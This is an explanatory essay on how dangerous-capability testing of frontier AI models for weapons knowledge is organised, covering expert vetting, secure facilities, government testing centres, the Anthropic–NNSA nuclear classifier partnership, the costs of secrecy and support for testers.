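A security clearance is a government's decision that someone may see classified information. Investigators look into the person's finances, foreign contacts and criminal record, and governments usually clear only their own citizens. An agency or an approved contractor has to sponsor the expert, and the investigation can take months. People with a clearance may still read only the files at that level that they need for their work.

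Contracts set out what testers must keep secret and who pays if something goes wrong. A developer that indemnifies an expert promises to cover the expert's losses, such as legal fees in an export case, but it can't protect the expert from a prison sentence. Freelance contracts often make the freelancer cover the client's losses instead. No developer appears to have published the indemnity it offers weapons experts, so experts have good reason to read that clause before accepting a job.

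A tester's ordinary laptop may copy files to cloud storage or send text to a writing assistant, so a cautious organisation provides a separate computer that can reach only the model and the project's own storage. For classified work, the computer is kept in a guarded room on a network with no connection to the internet.

Frontier models are hard to test in isolation because they run on large clusters of chips. Either the developer installs the model in a government facility and worries that it will be stolen, or government testers send their questions to the developer's servers, where the developer might record them. The US government's AI testing centre is working on this problem with OpenMined, which develops privacy software. ExecutiveGov describes their aim as rigorous testing even when the two sides can't share data, models or test questions.

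The tester's login needs protection too. Anthropic believes that Claude Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", so an account with access to that version is worth stealing even if the tester has never used it. Restricting each account to one computer, closing it when the contract ends, and giving each grader the plans for only one scenario would limit the damage.

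Test results are hard to delete completely because copies of a transcript can remain in the developer's logs, in backups and in an expert's email. Safety monitoring may create more copies, since a system that flags dangerous conversations will also flag tests, and someone may then read them. Deleting everything would prevent anyone from checking the verdict later or giving the next model the same test. A sensible compromise is for experts to keep nothing and for the developer to store one encrypted copy with a deletion date.

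Before publication, reviewers remove information that could help an attacker. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), which covers its protections against weapons misuse, is a redacted version of an internal document. The company withheld information that could enable attackers, along with proprietary information and unfinished analyses. Unless each redaction is labeled with its reason, readers can't tell whether it protects the public or the company.

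### Experts hired by the developer

Hiring experts directly is usually quickest, and it lets them tell the engineers exactly what a model got wrong. A specialist firm can save more time by vetting experts once and supplying them to several developers, but it may then collect sensitive notes from all of those developers.

In Anthropic's 2025 bioweapons trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a weapon. Two outside firms supplied participants, and a third graded the plans. According to the Future of Life Institute, one group could use a version of Claude without safeguards. Any of the firms could have been careless with the plans, but checking each firm's security would have taken time, and the two-day limit was presumably meant to save time.

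The developer also decides whether outsiders see the evidence. The *Review of the CB risk determination* for Claude Mythos 5.1 calls it "highly concerning" that Anthropic did not ask third parties to assess the model's chemical and biological capabilities or verify the company's conclusion. Keeping the work in-house means fewer people could leak it, but it also leaves the company to judge its own product.

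### Government testers

The US centre that tests AI models is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI* reports that the centre signed its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them.

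The agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. They allow testing in classified environments, where a cleared evaluator can compare a model's answer with classified information. NIST (2026) says that developers often supply models with safeguards reduced or removed, and that evaluators from across government may take part. An interagency group called the TRAINS Taskforce gives regular feedback.

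Government testing still depends partly on companies. In October 2026, Scale AI, the data company whose contractors are suing it over psychological injuries, published a test it had developed with CAISSI on chemistry, a subject the government chose. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that experts compiled 600 questions with both harmless and harmful uses, and that people with PhD-level knowledge reviewed them.

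Scale keeps the questions private so that developers can't train their models on them, which also keeps the questions from attackers. About 30 models averaged roughly 50% accuracy, and they usually answered even when they recognised that a question could serve a harmful purpose.

An expert considering government work would struggle to find out who will be in charge of CAISI or what the rules are. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites a report by The Information that the administration planned in October to move three of the centre's senior officials. The White House finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

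A more open process began in November. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), where SI stands for superintelligence, invites comments on draft guidance until 22 February 2027. Weapons experts could ask for standards on indemnity and counselling in their comments.

AISI, the centre's British counterpart, is part of a government department, and companies give it access to their models voluntarily. In its job advertisements, AISI has required checks of identity, right to work, employment history and criminal record, strongly preferred people who can pass a counter-terrorist check, and warned that some posts need higher clearance. Applicants for the higher levels normally need several years' residence in the UK, so a newly arrived specialist may have to wait to take one of those posts.

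AISI publishes some of its findings but protects the material behind them. In May 2024 it reported that several models had answered more than 600 chemistry and biology questions about as well as people with PhD-level training. It kept the questions secret and identified the five models tested only by colour. This protected the answer key and the companies, but the public could not tell which product performed best.

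### Anthropic and the US nuclear agency

A developer would struggle to write its own answer key for grading a model's answers about nuclear weapons, because many of the best-qualified graders are not allowed to share what they know with the developer.

In April 2024, Anthropic began working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that maintains the US nuclear arsenal. NNSA staff red-teamed Claude 3 Sonnet and later Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). In its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic said that it didn't publish the results and that the agency gave it only high-level metrics and guidance.

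Under this arrangement, the most sensitive outputs are read only by people who already know the secrets and work in secure facilities. Anthropic's employees never see these reviewers' corrections, so they can't leak them, and they don't have to determine whether a freelance physicist's notes have become Restricted Data.

But engineers wouldn't know what to fix if they learned only that a model had failed, so the agency eventually told them more. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* describes how, after a year of testing, NNSA wrote a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The agency prepared the list at a classification level that allowed company staff to read it.

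Anthropic used the list to build a classifier. To test it, staff took example prompts from NNSA, generated hundreds of artificial ones, and ran them through the classifier. NNSA checked the results against the correct labels, and Anthropic made changes and repeated the process. This allowed them to test the classifier without NNSA revealing its secrets or Anthropic handing over its users' conversations.

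The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%. These figures imply that nearly three quarters of the prompts were harmful, whereas almost all real conversations are harmless. If Anthropic used 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless, and flagging none of 80 is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of about 4%. In real use, the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations about events in the Middle East.

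Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, has a background in nuclear safety and calls the project security theatre. AI Now Institute's *Anthropic has a plan* summarises her argument that a model that never had access to nuclear secrets can't reveal any, so the classifier is pointless. This underestimates what a model might piece together from public facts, which is how Howard Morland produced his article on the hydrogen bomb. But outsiders can't settle the argument, because the evidence of what Claude could do is secret.

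The partnership may also have ended. In early 2026, after a dispute over military uses of Claude, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months to phase it out. Salem (2026), in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, quotes an agency spokesperson as saying that the Department of Energy was reviewing all its existing contracts with the company. It is unclear whether the testing continued after the six months ended, around September.

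| | Developer's experts | Government testers | Nuclear partnership |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who judges the answers | Employees, consultants or a specialist firm | Government staff, many with clearance | Staff of the agency that holds the secrets |
| What the developer receives | Scores and detailed notes | Findings that the government chooses to share | Metrics, guidance and a list of warning signs |
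| What the public can check | Whatever the developer publishes | Summaries, sometimes without the models' names | Almost nothing about the weapons tests |
| Main dependence | The developer's money and goodwill | Companies' cooperation and political support | Both sides' willingness to continue |

### The costs of restricting access

Each requirement shrinks the pool of experts. Suppose 400 people in a country could grade difficult questions about a particular weapon. If half are citizens, a quarter of those have clearance or could soon get it, and a third of those want the work, about 17 are left. Those 17 would read nearly all the dangerous material, and a hostile government would have a short list of people to approach.

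Vetting also takes time. A developer that hopes to release a model in six weeks can't wait months for a new expert's clearance, so it will probably call the same people again. Even with cleared staff in place, government review can take weeks. Under a June 2026 executive order on AI, developers of models with advanced hacking abilities are asked to give the government access for up to 30 days before trusted partners receive them. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people who run uplift studies, and one problem they describe is that models change quickly. The model may be out of date by the time a careful study of it is finished.

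Secret results are hard to check. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu criticises the executive order because the director of the National Security Agency helps set the classified standard and also decides which models meet it. No outsider can catch a mistake. Her example concerns hacking, but a classified weapons test could have the same flaw. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from a Norwegian research centre, examines how transparent and verifiable the company's report was, but did not involve testing the models.

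Dependence is a problem in all three arrangements. A consultant who wants another contract has a reason not to delay a launch, and a government team can lose access if it embarrasses a company that cooperates voluntarily. Liu suggests using federally funded research centres, which already have secure facilities and don't rely on developers for money. She concedes this would add time and cost. It would also leave the centres dependent on the government.

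Defenders of secrecy can reply that wider access would endanger both the experts and the public. Each new reader of an answer key is another person who could be threatened for it. Suppose that each reader also has a 0.5% chance of leaking it in a given year, through carelessness, theft or threats. The chance of at least one leak that year is about 10% with 20 independent readers and about 63% with 200. The 0.5% is invented, but even a small risk per reader adds up, so careful vetting can't fully make up for a large readership.

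This is a convincing reason not to publish answer keys, but a much weaker reason to prevent a second cleared team from regrading a sample of the answers, because that might add only five readers. It also doesn't justify hiding how many experts took part, how they were paid or how often they disagreed. Those facts would be of little use to an attacker and would help the public decide how far to trust the verdict.

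### Legal advice and someone to talk to

Developers and governments say much more about protecting weapons information than about looking after the people who handle it. Anthropic's account of the nuclear partnership explains how the two sides protected secrets and users' data, but doesn't mention legal advice or counselling for the testers. AISI has promised to consider researchers' well-being when it helps plan CSAM tests, but there seems to be no equivalent public commitment for people who test weapons knowledge.

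Government employees probably have the best access to support. They can usually consult their agency's lawyers, and they can discuss a disturbing answer with cleared colleagues. A consultant working alone may have neither option. Lawyers for a developer or university represent that institution rather than the individual expert, so an expert worried about an export violation may need to pay for independent advice.

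Clearance can also make people reluctant to seek help. The US questionnaire states that counselling alone is not a reason to refuse clearance, but applicants still have to answer questions about certain diagnoses and about conditions that could affect their judgement. A tester who can't sleep after reading a plausible attack plan might not tell anyone. Organisations could reduce this reluctance by explaining what applicants must report and offering a counsellor who has clearance but no role in vetting.

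An NDA can discourage testers from seeking help even when doing so would reveal no secrets. NDAs for weapons testing should therefore state that testers may discuss their feelings with a doctor or therapist and any legal problem with their own lawyer.

Experts may also need someone to talk to when they think the client is making a mistake, as David Relman did after testing a chatbot. A contact outside the product team who is allowed to see the evidence and take it to the board would give them an alternative to keeping quiet or calling a journalist.

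### University teams that find hazardous output by accident

University researchers can encounter dangerous material without any of these arrangements in place. Feffer and colleagues found descriptions of violence while reading the results of automated attacks. A similar experiment with chemistry questions could produce a workable recipe for a weapon, and a doctoral student might be the first to see it. By then, the software running the experiment may already have copied the recipe to a folder shared with researchers in several countries.

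Universities have committees for related risks, but they can miss weapons-related testing of AI models. Ethics boards mainly protect human participants, so they may never see an experiment in which one model attacks another. Biosafety committees deal mostly with organisms and laboratory work. Many American universities have an export control office, but a computer scientist studying chatbots may not think to contact it.

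The researchers' ordinary habits can increase the risk. They might ask a chemist whether the recipe would work, and the answer could be more dangerous than the recipe. They might also email the recipe to the developer as proof of a flaw or include it in the dataset they publish with their paper.

A small team that can't build a secure facility can still agree on a plan before the experiment starts. Software could hide replies on the most sensitive subjects until a named person has checked them, and the raw results could go into a folder that only two people can open. Anyone who finds something alarming should restrict access to it, tell the export control office without including the text, and let that office decide who may assess it. The person who found it should also have someone to talk to. Nobody appears to have counted how often such discoveries happen, and a team that handled one badly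 would have good reasons not to publish an account.
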